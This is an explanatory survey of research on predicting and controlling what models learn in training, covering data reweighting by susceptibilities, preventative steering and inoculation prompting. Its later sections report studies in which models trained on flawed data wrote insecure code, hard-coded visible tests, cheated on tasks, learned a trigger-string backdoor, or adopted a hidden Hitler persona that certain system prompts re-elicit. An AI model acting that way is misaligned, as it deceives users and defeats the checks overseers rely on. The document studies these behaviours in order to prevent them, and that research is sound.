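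### Tracing a known regression

AllenAI, also called Ai2, published its own account of the work in September 2026. Ai2 (2026) distinguishes between explaining a known problem and finding one that nobody had thought to test for. The increase in harmful responses is the first kind, because safety tests would have caught it anyway. Ai2 reports that Goodfire traced part of the increase to Dolci pairs in which the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the other refused, but does not say how large a part.

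A developer who already knows that refusals have become rarer may not need the full procedure. Searching for rejected responses that begin with a stock refusal would probably find many of the same pairs, and Xiao and Aranguri had done something similar for OLMo 2 with a probe. But the feature clusters let a developer notice the problem before training and see that it is concentrated in certain kinds of prompt, such as fiction.

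The tracing depended on Ai2's public data, checkpoints and evaluation suite. Leon Bergen, one of the paper's main authors, told Ai2 that his team could change one component of the pipeline and measure the effect without guessing at the rest. Most developers of large models publish neither their preference data nor their intermediate checkpoints, so only their own staff could do the same tracing on those models.

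Ai2's article retells Goodfire's results and reports no new experiments. It goes slightly further than the paper in one claim, that preference training made Olmo more willing to write the fan fiction. The paper's measurements of that behaviour are for Llama-3.1-8B trained on AllenAI's data.

Goodfire is building the method into Silico, a product for companies that train models, and its announcement claims more than the paper does. The opening summary claims that the method predicts what reinforcement learning will amplify, but the reported experiments all use DPO, which trains on responses that exist before training starts. Goodfire lists reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and other online training among its plans. The announcement also says that the pipeline identified a planted habit of mentioning goblins. The paper describes only attempts to remove that habit, using a direction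 built from separate examples of it.

As of early October 2026, no one appears to have published an independent replication of the forecasts. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) uses SAE features to change the model during preference training on UltraFeedback, not to forecast what the data will teach. A replication would be feasible, since Dolci and the OLMo checkpoints are public and Goodfire's map of the Dolci clusters is online. In the most useful version, researchers would write down the forecasts before training, compare them with a language model's guesses, and test the trained model on prompts from outside Dolci.

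## Reweighting examples to change which internal structure forms

The Dolci forecasts start from a dataset and predict what a model will learn from it. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) instead choose a change in the model's internal structure, then compute how to reweight the training data to produce it. The structure might be a circuit, a group of components that carry out one computation together. Wang and Murfet target structure rather than answers because two models can give the same answers on all the training data but behave differently on other inputs, if they compute their answers in different ways.

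### Measuring how a component responds to data

The method starts with a component C, which is any subset of the model's weights. A typical choice is an attention head, a part of a layer that moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. Let w* be the trained weights and L the average loss on the training data. With everything outside C frozen at its trained value, define

φ_C(w) = L(w) − L(w*)

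This is how much the loss rises when C's weights move away from where training left them. It depends on which way they move, so the next step is to average over many settings of the weights near w*. The settings have the same kind of probabilities as in the Bayesian influence function:

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

Here n is the number of training examples, β sets how strongly the loss counts, and γ keeps the weights near w*. μ_C is the average of φ_C under these probabilities. The list of these averages, one for each component, describes the model's structure, and the goal of patterning is to change this list.

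Now suppose we shift a small share h of the data's weight onto one token y in one context x, where the model's loss is ℓ_xy. The average loss becomes L + h(ℓ_xy − L), and the derivative of μ_C at h = 0 is again a covariance:

χ_xy = (1/nβ) dμ_C/dh = −Cov(φ_C, ℓ_xy − L)

This is the per-token susceptibility, which Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Structural Inference*. The name comes from physics, where susceptibility describes how strongly a material responds to a weak external field. Replacing φ_C with the loss on a query gives the Bayesian influence function. *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) treats both as cases of one formula.

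The sign of the susceptibility can also indicate what the component does. Suppose the changes to a head that make "cat" less likely after "the" mostly raise the overall loss. The covariance is then positive and the susceptibility negative. After subtracting the head's average, Baker and colleagues take a negative value to suggest that the head helps to predict "cat" here, and a positive value to suggest that it works against that prediction.

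### Inverting the matrix

Put the susceptibilities in a matrix χ with one row for each component and one column for each token or training example. For a small change dh in the weights of the data, the structure changes by

dμ = χ dh

if we ignore the constant nβ. Patterning fixes dμ and solves for dh. There are usually far more examples than components, so many different reweightings would produce the same change. The Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, written χ†, picks the one with the smallest sum of squares:

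dh = χ† dμ

For example, suppose there is one component and two examples that each affect it with strength 1. We could raise μ by 1 by adding 1 to the weight of the first example, or by adding 0.5 to the weight of each. The pseudoinverse gives the second option, because its sum of squared weight changes, 0.5² + 0.5², is less than 1².

The cost of a change depends on how strongly the data affect it. Take two structures and two data patterns, where the first pattern affects only the first structure, with strength 2, and the second affects only the second, with strength 0.5:

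χ = [2, 0; 0, 0.5] and χ† = [0.5, 0; 0, 2]

A unit change in the first structure takes 0.5 of reweighting, and a unit change in the second takes 2. Measurement error also matters more for the second structure, because its coupling is weaker. If we had measured that coupling as 0.25 instead of 0.5, we would reweight by 4 and the structure would move by 2, twice as far as intended. Underestimating the strong coupling by the same amount would make us overshoot by only 14%. If a coupling is zero, no reweighting of the available data will produce the change.

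In practice, each token affects many components. Singular value decomposition of the matrix pairs each pattern in the data with a pattern across the components. For each pair, the amount of reweighting needed to produce one unit of change in the component pattern is one divided by the singular value.

### Speeding up and delaying a circuit

Wang and Murfet first tried this on a language model with 3 million parameters. It has two layers of eight attention heads each and no feed-forward layers, and was trained on part of the Pile, a public collection of text. Models like this form an induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. If "the cat" appeared earlier and "the" appears again, the circuit finds the earlier occurrence and predicts "cat". The circuit needs heads in the first layer that attend to the previous token and heads in the second that copy the token that followed the earlier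 occurrence.

Earlier work had linked this circuit to the second principal component of the susceptibility matrix. That component accounts for only 2.2% of the variance, compared with 95.8% for the first. Tokens that complete a repeated sequence have strongly negative scores on it. In one sample of text, the most negative scores were for tokens in rare biological terms that had already appeared.

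To change the circuit, Wang and Murfet weighted each token's loss according to its score. Tokens above 0 kept a weight of 1, tokens below −2 got a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4 depending on the condition, and tokens in between got intermediate weights. They trained four models from scratch in each condition. When tokens below −2 had a weight of 0, induction heads hardly formed. With a weight of 2 or 4, the heads formed earlier and matched repeated sequences more strongly. The ordinary models typically had one induction head and sometimes two, whereas models trained with a weight of 4 often had three.

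Setting the weight to 0 also changed the heads' responses to word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets. All the reweighted models whose loss Wang and Murfet plotted did worse on the original text than the ordinary model, and the one without induction patterns did worst.

This is good evidence that the measurement picks out data that matter for the circuit. It is weaker evidence for the equation, which supplied a direction in the data while the researchers chose the weights themselves. A simple search for repeated pairs of words would find many of the same tokens. The measurement took 7.7 billion forward passes (runs of the model on one sample), or about 500 times as much compute as training the model. That covered only enough text for about 4,000 training steps, so the researchers repeated the text to reach about 20,000.

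### Why the posterior prefers some solutions

Choosing between two circuits that do the same job is harder than strengthening one. For this, Wang and Murfet use the local learning coefficient λ, which measures how tightly the loss constrains a solution. Let vol(ε) be the volume of weight settings around w* whose loss is within ε of the minimum. Then

λ = −lim log₂ [vol(ε/2) / vol(ε)] as ε → 0

With one parameter and a loss of θ², the acceptable settings run from −√ε to √ε. Halving ε shrinks this range by a factor of √2, so λ = ½. With two parameters and a loss of θ₁² + θ₂², the acceptable settings fill a circle whose area halves when ε halves, so λ = 1. If the second parameter has no effect on the loss, λ drops back to ½. Large networks have many directions in parameter space with little or no effect on the loss, so their coefficients can be far below half the number of parameters.

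The coefficient matters because a Bayesian posterior adds up the probability of every setting that implements a solution. After n examples, a setting whose average loss exceeds the minimum by ε is less probable by a factor of e^(−nε), so only settings within about 1/n of the minimum still count. Their volume shrinks in proportion to n^(−λ). Ignoring smaller terms, the odds of solution A over solution B are therefore

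e^(n(L_B − L_A)) × n^(λ_B − λ_A)

If both have the same loss, the one with the lower coefficient is favoured. With 200,000 examples and coefficients of 10 and 10.5, the odds are about 450 to 1. But this preference only matters when the losses are very nearly equal. If B's loss were lower by 0.0001 nats per example, that alone would favour B by about 485 million to 1.

The coefficient λ depends on the data, so a developer could make an unwanted solution less likely by adding examples that raise its λ. This requires the same susceptibilities as before, with the whole network as the component, because nβ times the average of φ estimates λ.

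### Two ways to check brackets

The test case is a set of 270 small transformers from *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), trained to judge whether a sequence of up to 40 brackets is correctly formed. A model can solve the task by checking nesting, so that no bracket closes before it opens and all of them close by the end, or just by counting whether there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. The training data leave out every sequence on which the two rules disagree, such as "))((", so both rules get a perfect score in training. The models are then tested on the omitted sequences, where a nesting model rejects them all and scores 1, while a counting model accepts them all and scores 0.

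Most of the models ended up close to one of two rules, counting or nesting. One-layer models never learned nesting. Weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights during training, made counting more common in three-layer models and nesting more common in two-layer models.

Wang and Murfet wanted to control which rule wins. The matrix now has just two rows, one for each solution. To favour nesting, they ask for a lower coefficient for nesting and a higher one for counting. If the two rows are uncorrelated and of equal size, the equation reduces to

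dh ∝ χ_count − χ_nest

So if extra weight on a sequence would raise the counting coefficient by 0.6 and the nesting coefficient by 0.1, the sequence should get more weight. To find such sequences, they computed susceptibilities for 1,024 training sequences on 30 of the existing models, then compared the three models that had the highest test scores to the three that had the lowest.

The sequences that were hardest for nesting models, relative to counting models, were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, like "(())))". Wang and Murfet call these "almost nested". Perhaps they are hard because the nesting is correct until the last two brackets. The sequences that were hardest for counting models, relative to nesting models, were "almost equal" ones such as "))(())", where the counts differ by two and closing brackets are ahead for at least as much of the sequence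 as opening ones. Both rules reject both kinds of sequence, so neither kind is evidence for one rule over the other.

They wrote programs to generate more sequences of each kind, which replaced some of the 100,000 incorrect sequences in the training data. One dataset got two copies each of 18,300 almost nested sequences, and another got four copies each of 19,000 almost equal ones. They measured the coefficients of 15 existing models on each dataset and then trained 100 new models on each.

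| Training data | Coefficient of nesting models | Coefficient of counting models | Mean test score of new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| More almost nested | Rose | Hardly changed | 0.004 |
| More almost equal | Fell a lot | Fell less | 0.497 |

With more almost nested sequences in the training data, all 100 models learned to count. A reader of the data might well have predicted the opposite, because the added sequences seem to teach careful nesting.

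The almost equal sequences also moved the models in the intended direction, but they did so by making nesting easier rather than making counting harder, as planned. Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes to the data were too large for a first-order formula. They attribute the smaller effect to how common these sequences already were. About 3,700 in 100,000 random sequences were almost equal, compared with about 500 that were almost nested.

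The procedure also relied heavily on human judgement. The most extreme sequences on the counting side were correctly nested, but Wang and Murfet couldn't see a pattern in them and used the incorrectly nested ones instead. They then based the new data on their own description of the pattern rather than on weights from the equation. The experiment therefore shows that susceptibilities can point to the kind of example that determines which of two algorithms a model learns, but it gives less evidence about how accurate the computed weights are.

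### Does gradient descent follow the posterior?

The argument about coefficients concerns a Bayesian posterior, but ordinary gradient-based training produced these models. Wang and Murfet call the link between the posterior and gradient-based training a hypothesis with some theoretical and experimental support, and they count their own results as more support.

The models trained on the original data are a reason for caution. Their mean score of 0.310 suggests that models learned the nesting rule in very roughly a third of the runs. With 200,000 examples and equal loss, the formula gives such close odds only if the two coefficients differ by about 0.07. With a difference of 0.5, almost every run would have produced the same rule. The coefficients may have been nearly equal, but it seems at least as likely that the random seed affects which rule a model learns in a way that the posterior does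 not describe. The coefficient could still be useful for predicting which way the odds will move.

Truong (2026) raises a related objection in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*. A susceptibility describes an average over weights near the current ones, which may differ from what the network does when training continues. Truong adds that the framework does not address whether the response is reproducible. Truong directly measured the response to a different intervention in one-layer transformers learning modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder). The experiment tripled the weight decay for 200 steps and compared the result with an otherwise identical run. After 500 steps, the effect on test loss varied little across repeated continuations from one checkpoint compared with the differences between checkpoints, with a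 reliability of 0.93. Repeating the experiment with reweighted data instead of extra weight decay would directly test susceptibilities.

### Removing style bias from a reward model

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, September 2026) was the first paper to apply the method to a larger model, a reward model built from Gemma 2 9B. A reward model learns from preference pairs to score responses, and its scores are then used as the reward in reinforcement learning. This one was trained on 74,508 pairs.

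Reward models often give higher scores to long or heavily formatted answers. The RM-Bench benchmark measures this by comparing right and wrong answers written in several styles. The right answer is longer or more formatted in Easy comparisons, the styles match in Normal comparisons, and the wrong answer is longer or more formatted in Hard comparisons. The original model chose the right answer in 87.6% of Easy comparisons and 42.4% of Hard ones.

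The researchers used the model's loss on each of the three sets of comparisons instead of the loss of a component. This makes the method closer to running an influence function backwards than to designing a circuit. They specified a higher loss on Easy and a lower loss on Normal and Hard, then used the pseudoinverse to compute a weight for every training pair. About 5% of the weights were negative, so they swapped the chosen and rejected responses for those pairs. They then retrained the model with five seeds.

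Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard comparisons but fell by 14.0 on Easy ones and by 1.5 on Normal ones, where style gives no clue. So the new model relied less on style but was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The gain on Hard comparisons was uneven, at 36.0 points for chat and 0.3 for code. The researchers took both the target and the test from RM-Bench. They also checked the results on RewardBench 2, where accuracy fell by 1.4 points, but they had used that benchmark too when choosing their settings.

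The worst side effect was on harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. Accuracy on the Easy comparisons for these questions fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The weights partly explain the drop. In 2,112 training pairs, the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. These pairs teach a model not to refuse needlessly, but their average weight was only 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. When the researchers set those weights back to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the gain on Hard comparisons remained. Although every pair has its own weight, the researchers changed the weights of this whole class together and did not test the effect of a single pair.

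They also tried a more detailed target with fifteen losses, one for each type of prompt and level of difficulty. This nearly eliminated the drop on harmless questions and still gained 10.2 points on Hard comparisons, but accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points.

Reweighting by length alone worked much worse, so the susceptibilities contributed something. But the changes were again far too large for the first-order formula, since the requested shifts in loss were about as big as the losses themselves. Wang and colleagues say the theory supplies only a direction, and that its usefulness at this strength is an empirical finding. They tuned the strength by trial and error. Elliott and Murfet (2026) proved that estimates of susceptibilities become accurate as the dataset grows, but that does not guarantee that the pseudoinverse is accurate.

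Other methods do as well or better on this problem. SteerRM suppresses formatting features while a reward model runs, without retraining it, and has gained up to 13.2 points on Hard comparisons with a different model. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on a set of 40 million preference pairs reached 93.5%, compared with 56.6% here. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200 GPUs, and each new target requires another full training run.

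Reusing weights across models can save some of that compute. Weights computed on the 9-billion-parameter model improved Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 points in Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B.

All these interventions set the example weights once, before training starts, and Wang and Murfet leave adjusting them during training to later work. The weights also have to be derived from an already trained model. The bracket experiment, for example, needed models that had learned each of the two rules. A developer who wants to prevent a structure therefore has to let it form at least once, though the results on Gemma suggest that it might only need to form in a smaller model from the same family.

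## Supplying an unwanted trait from outside during training

A developer can change the training conditions instead of reweighting the examples. For example, if a set of arithmetic texts uses pirate speech, the developer can tell the model to talk like a pirate during training and leave that instruction out afterwards. The instruction already makes the pirate words likely, so training doesn't need to change the weights as much to produce them.

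The two main ways to supply an unwanted trait from outside during training are preventative steering, which adds the trait's direction to the model's activations, and inoculation prompting, which asks for the trait in the training prompt. Both can weaken the trait in the trained model, though they sound likely to strengthen it. The explanation goes back to where training would end up if it ran to completion.

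### The best policy under a reward

The argument behind the Dolci forecasts used a formula for the best possible model under a reward r and a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀. To derive it, we write out what training maximises:

E_π[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E_π is the average over responses sampled from the model π, and KL is the KL divergence. The formula, written out in full, is

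π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Rearranging gives r = β log(π*/π₀) + β log Z. If we substitute this into the objective, π₀ cancels and we are left with

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the optimal model. It is an exponential tilt of the starting distribution, meaning that distribution multiplied by the exponential of the reward.

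If the reward is again a sum of parts rⱼ, one for each concept, the exponential splits into a product:

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × f₁(x, y) × f₂(x, y) × …, where fⱼ = exp(rⱼ/β)

Suppose a model mentions goblins in 20% of its responses before training, and the training signal favours goblins by a factor of 4. The weight on goblin responses becomes 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 and the weight on the others stays at 0.8, so the trained model mentions goblins 50% of the time. But if a prompt or a steering vector already multiplies the odds of goblins by 4, the model mentions them 50% of the time from the first training step. It has nothing left to learn about goblins, and when we remove the prompt or vector, the rate returns to 20%. Bhalla and colleagues call this explaining away the concept.

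The aid has to be about as strong as the training signal:

| Factor supplied by the aid | Goblin rate when training starts | Factor left to learn | Goblin rate without the aid, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no aid) | 20% | 4 | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 2 | 33% |
| 4 | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 8 | 67% | ½ | 11% |

If the aid is too weak, the model still learns some of the trait. If it is too strong, the model learns to counteract it and ends up with less of the trait than it had before.

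### What the calculation assumes

Like the argument behind the Dolci forecasts, the calculation assumes that concepts are independent. But a prompt used to elicit goblins will probably also make responses more playful and more like fantasy stories. The model would then learn less playfulness from the training examples, because the prompt already accounts for some of it, even if the developer wanted the model to learn that trait.

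It also assumes that what the model learns with the aid carries over when the aid is removed. Training uses prompts that include the request for goblins, and the formula makes no prediction about prompts without it. The model might learn a useful skill but show it only when the request is present. It might also learn the unwanted trait but show it only on prompts that resemble the request.

The target also has to stay fixed. In supervised fine-tuning it does, because the responses already exist. In reinforcement learning, whether it stays fixed depends on how the developer measures the penalty. If the penalty compares the model with a starting model that has the same aid, the reward multiplies the aided odds by 4 again. The rate during training then rises from 50% to 80%, and the model still learns the full factor of 4.

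The same problem arises in DPO, which compares the trained model with a reference model. One version of the DPO loss that Bhalla and colleagues derive avoids it by adding a term for the aid:

−log σ(βΔ_θ + λΔA)

Here Δ_θ is again how much more training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one. ΔA is the same difference for the aid, and λ is a constant. At the start of training, Δ_θ is zero and the push from a pair is proportional to σ(−λΔA). This factor is 0.5 without an aid and 0.12 if λΔA = 2. Pairs whose labels favour goblins therefore count for less, and pairs whose labels disfavour them count for more. But the smaller push applies to every difference between the two responses, so the model also learns less of anything good in the same pair.

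### Preventative steering

Anthropic tested preventative steering with its persona vectors, on datasets built to make models evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucinate. During fine-tuning, the researchers replaced the activation h with

h + αv

where v is the vector for the unwanted trait and the coefficient α sets the strength. After training, they stopped adding the vector. Anthropic compares this to a vaccine, since a dose of "evil" during training makes the model more resistant to evil training data.

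Training normally and then subtracting the vector whenever the model writes also reduced the traits, but it lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Preventative steering kept the traits low with little or no loss on MMLU.

MMLU measures what the model already knew, so it cannot show whether steering interferes with learning. In a follow-up, the researchers taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training cut-off, each rephrased as 20 short conversations. They suspected that this would make the model hallucinate more. Before training, the model would have been unlikely to state either a new fact or an invented one, so learning new facts might teach it to make claims it is unsure of. They added the hallucination vector at every layer, tried a range of coefficients, and compared the two kinds of steering at the strength that returned the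 hallucination score to its original level of about 20 on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Method | Coefficient | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | – | 93% |
| Fine-tuning, then steering against hallucination | 2.0 | 37% |
| Fine-tuning with preventative steering | 1.25 | 79% |

Preventative steering did much better than steering after training, but accuracy still fell by 14 points. The concepts may not be independent here. If the hallucination vector partly represents a willingness to state unfamiliar things, adding it during training would also supply some of what the model needs to learn a new fact, and the model would not learn that part itself.

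The researchers also tried preventative steering on correct medical advice and on responses the model had generated itself, neither of which induces the traits. The evil score was already near zero and stayed there. The sycophancy and hallucination scores started above zero and fell to about zero, the overshoot that the goblin calculation predicts. If 20% of both the training responses and the model's own responses mention goblins, and an aid multiplies the odds of a mention by 4, the model has to learn to multiply the odds by ¼ to compensate. Its rate without the aid then falls to about 6%.

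The steered model kept its general ability in a preliminary run on the correct medical advice. After training with the evil vector at a coefficient of 3, it scored 72.3 on MMLU, compared with 68.8 after the same training without steering and 72.4 before any training. The rate of medical mistakes fell from 12% to 4% with or without steering. But a trait can be useful in moderation, as when a model agrees with a user who is right, and neither test measures whether steering removed too much of it.

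### Inoculation prompting

Two groups independently developed inoculation prompting in 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added a system prompt (an instruction that comes before the conversation) to the training examples and left the responses unchanged. They removed the prompt at test time.

In the simplest experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school maths problems with the answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both habits and used them on unrelated questions. When the training prompt said "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never answered in Spanish afterwards, but still often used capitals. When the training prompt asked for capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitals. The Spanish prompt also made GPT-4.1 learn capitals less well, but it did not have this effect on Qwen2.5-7B.

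Different examples can also have different prompts. Tan and colleagues made a dataset in which half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. Ordinary training produced a model that answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When they added the Spanish prompt to only the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French. A developer could in principle write a separate prompt for every example, but this experiment used one prompt for half the dataset, and most of the others used one for the whole dataset.

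The method also reduces emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues used three datasets that cause it: one with insecure code, one with answers that cheat on their tasks, and one with strange tastes in art and music, such as out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced misaligned answers for all three. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code, presumably because the prompt already supplied the malice, so training only had to teach the code.

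Several controls suggest that the prompt works through its meaning. On insecure code, a prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked, but a similar prompt that didn't mention them did not. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5-7B that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as an explicit request for Spanish. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect, so a newly learned association may not be enough.

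The prompt can also describe a trait that appears only under a hidden condition. Tan and colleagues mixed 6,000 examples of secure code with 6,000 of insecure code in which the user's message contained a special string. A model trained on this mixture learned a backdoor, meaning that it became misaligned when the string was present. They largely prevented this by training with a prompt that described the model as being evil only when the user's message contains an unusual token. The prompt did not name the string. Prompts that did not mention a trigger were much less effective.

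### Flawed training data and the choice of prompt

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, focused more on whether a model can still learn a useful skill from flawed data. They put the request in the user's message because, in early tests, this harmed the skill less than putting it in a system prompt.

In one experiment, the researchers trained the base version of Qwen 2 7B only on Python solutions that passed the one visible test by hard-coding its answer. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the trained model still solved more problems correctly than it had before training. The researchers suggest that it learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from the bad solutions. All four prompts did better than training without an inoculation prompt and asking for good behaviour only at test time.

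They also trained Llama 3 8B on a set of restaurant reviews in which every review that mentioned ambiance had a high rating. At test time they reversed this pattern, so a model that relied on it would do badly. The best inoculation prompt, in which they told the model during training that such reviews have higher ratings, recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading pattern.

To choose a prompt, Wichers and colleagues suggest giving each candidate to the model before training and picking the one that produces the most unwanted behaviour. This fits the goblin calculation, where a weak aid leaves more to learn. They measured how well the rate before training correlated with how well the prompt worked:

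| Model | Skill to learn | Behaviour to avoid | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Rating reviews | Relying on mentions of ambiance | 0.90 |
| Qwen 2 7B base | Persuasive replies on Reddit | Harassment | 0.69 |
| Gemma 2B Instruct | Greatest common divisors | Agreeing with wrong answers | 0.57 |
| Mixtral Instruct | Python problems | Hard-coding the visible test | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2 7B base | Python problems | Hard-coding the visible test | None, as no prompt produced it |

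The correlations include neutral and irrelevant instructions, such as "Answer in English", which neither produce the behaviour nor prevent it. They are therefore better evidence that the rule can reject useless prompts than that it can choose among plausible ones. With Gemma, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. Three prompts that produced a lot of sycophancy before training did little to prevent it.

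The rule can also reject good prompts. An example of a cheating solution, placed in the training prompt, was among the best inoculations for Python, although it did not make Mixtral cheat before training. One possible reason is that a prompt can make the training responses much more likely without making them likely enough to appear in a sample. The derivation suggests measuring that directly, by comparing the log-probability of the training responses with and without the prompt:

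A(x, y) = log π₀(y | x, prompt) − log π₀(y | x)

This would not require sampling any responses, though Wichers and colleagues did not use it as their selection rule.

Both methods need someone to name the trait in advance. A developer who trained a model on old bird names would be unlikely to think of asking it to act as if it lived in the 19th century, unless someone had already forecast that effect. Steering also needs access to the model's activations and a vector that reliably produces the trait. Prompting needs only the text of the training data, but the model has to understand the request and keep responding to it. In early experiments on code and on Reddit replies, inoculation seemed to become less effective with longer training, perhaps because the model gradually stopped following the prompt.

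Inoculating clean data by mistake seems to do limited harm. Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of the intended skill when they inoculated clean data, though the model trained on Reddit replies became worse at following instructions. Inoculation may not work for some problems. Bhalla and colleagues tried using it to stop DPO from weakening a model's refusals, but they could not get consistent improvements and left it out of their results.

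### When the trait comes back

Most of the tests so far removed the inoculation prompt and put nothing similar in its place. Tan and colleagues noticed that other system prompts, including ones about the security of the model's code, could bring the misalignment back. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Conditional misalignment*, that a surprisingly wide range of prompts can do this.

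GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt, using eight random seeds, seemed well behaved without a system prompt. But they gave misaligned answers when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. Across all the system prompts, including the inoculation prompt itself, the rate of misaligned answers reached 31%.

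The effect was more extreme with a dataset that mixes 90 harmless answers matching Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favourite composer, with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions all specify an unusual answer format. After ordinary training, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used that format. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated ten models with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of them, the persona almost disappeared without a system prompt, but when the inoculation prompt was restored, those models claimed to be Hitler nearly 100% of the time. Some also claimed this when the prompt was "When roleplaying, be funny!" or even "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The rates varied widely between seeds. A different inoculation prompt, about well-known people of the 20th century, suppressed the persona in every run,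 and only very similar prompts brought it back.

If the prompt had fully accounted for the persona, the model would have learned nothing about it, and an instruction to avoid unexpected characters could hardly have triggered it. It seems more likely that the prompt accounted for only part of the behaviour, and that the model learned the rest as a habit tied to certain kinds of system prompt. Dubiński and colleagues describe a small experiment by Joseph Bejjani in which the prompts that best prevented misalignment were also the strongest triggers for it afterwards. The correlation was almost perfect, so a developer cannot avoid the problem just by choosing a more effective prompt.

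Varying the prompt does not reliably solve it either. In an older dataset, users ask for insecure code in many ways, always for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. GPT-4.1 trained on this dataset seemed safe on ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the question included similar wording about preparing a class. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, at 0.3%.

### Training on the model's own responses

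If the remaining habit comes from whatever the prompt fails to explain, it should be smaller when the prompt explains the data better. One way to achieve this is to train the model on responses it wrote itself under the same prompt. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. Training a model on an unfiltered sample of its own responses would barely change it, so they removed every response that contained a word beginning with "a", along with refusals and correct answers.

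GPT-4.1 then gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time under the exact inoculation prompt, compared with 21.6% when the training answers came from Qwen3-32B. Prompts with similar wording but a harmless or opposite meaning no longer triggered any misalignment. The same change helped DeepSeek-V3.1 a lot but did not help Qwen3-32B. Still, in both models, the less likely the model was to produce the training responses, the more misalignment came back, as the explanation predicts.

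DeepSeek-V3.1 also gave fewer misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt when its training data included the other model's reasoning (3.1%, compared with 6.3% when the researchers deleted the reasoning). The reasoning often includes a harmless motive, such as the user wanting a wrong answer, so it may act as a longer inoculation prompt.

These results may help explain why Anthropic reports more success in reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own responses and reasons before answering. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Monte MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic found that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from cheating on tasks by 75–90%, and Anthropic has started using it to train Claude. MacDiarmid's group thinks the prompt breaks a link, learned in pre-training, between cheating and being malicious. This mechanism differs somewhat from the goblin calculation,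 because the reward can still teach the model to cheat. The evaluations left out the inoculation prompt, so they do not show how the model behaves when the prompt is used again. When the group instead fine-tuned on existing responses with an added prompt that permitted cheating, misalignment remained, especially when the model acted as an agent.

### Attempts to remove the trigger

Later work has tried to predict which prompts bring a trait back, or to make them harder to find. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts recover more of the suppressed behaviour when their activations are closer to those from the inoculation prompt. A developer could use this to decide which prompts to test before release, but the tests would still miss any trigger that nobody thought to include.

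*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the English request with a specially trained token. After standard inoculation, models in the main comparisons gave misaligned answers 12–32% of the time when the prompt named the trait. With the new token, the rate was at most 8%, and in one test on Qwen it fell from 32% to 0.1%. But the method sometimes also hid behaviour that the researchers wanted to keep. OLMo, trained to include historical background in its answers, did so in 15–49% of them with the new token, compared with about 50% after standard inoculation. The method also failed on two of the tasks from Wichers and colleagues, greatest common divisors and Reddit replies.

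A special token does not always make the boundary precise. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applies a similar idea in midtraining, a stage between pre-training and post-training. All three new system prompts it tested increased misalignment. Prompts that negated the inoculation, or replaced the token with an English synonym, often increased it too, though the size of the effect varied widely between seeds.

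*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes a further training stage to remove the trigger. The inoculated model answers questions without a system prompt, and is then trained to give the same answers when the inoculation prompt is present. Because the target answers come from the inoculated model itself, the method can only work as well as the first inoculation did. It also targets only the trigger the developer already knows, whereas many of the triggers that Dubiński and colleagues found were prompts that nobody had used in training.

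## Blocking or confining what the gradient changes

A developer could edit the update itself instead of changing the training conditions. If one direction in the gradient corresponds to pirate speech, the developer could try removing that direction and keeping the rest.

For a unit vector v, the projection is

g′ = g − (v · g)v

where g is the gradient with respect to the residual stream. The new gradient g′ has no component along v. The weights in earlier layers get their gradients through g, so training no longer pushes them to write along v.

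Goodfire claims that if the data require the concept, the model will eventually find another way to express it. It describes the projection as fighting gradient descent and says good methods should avoid doing that.

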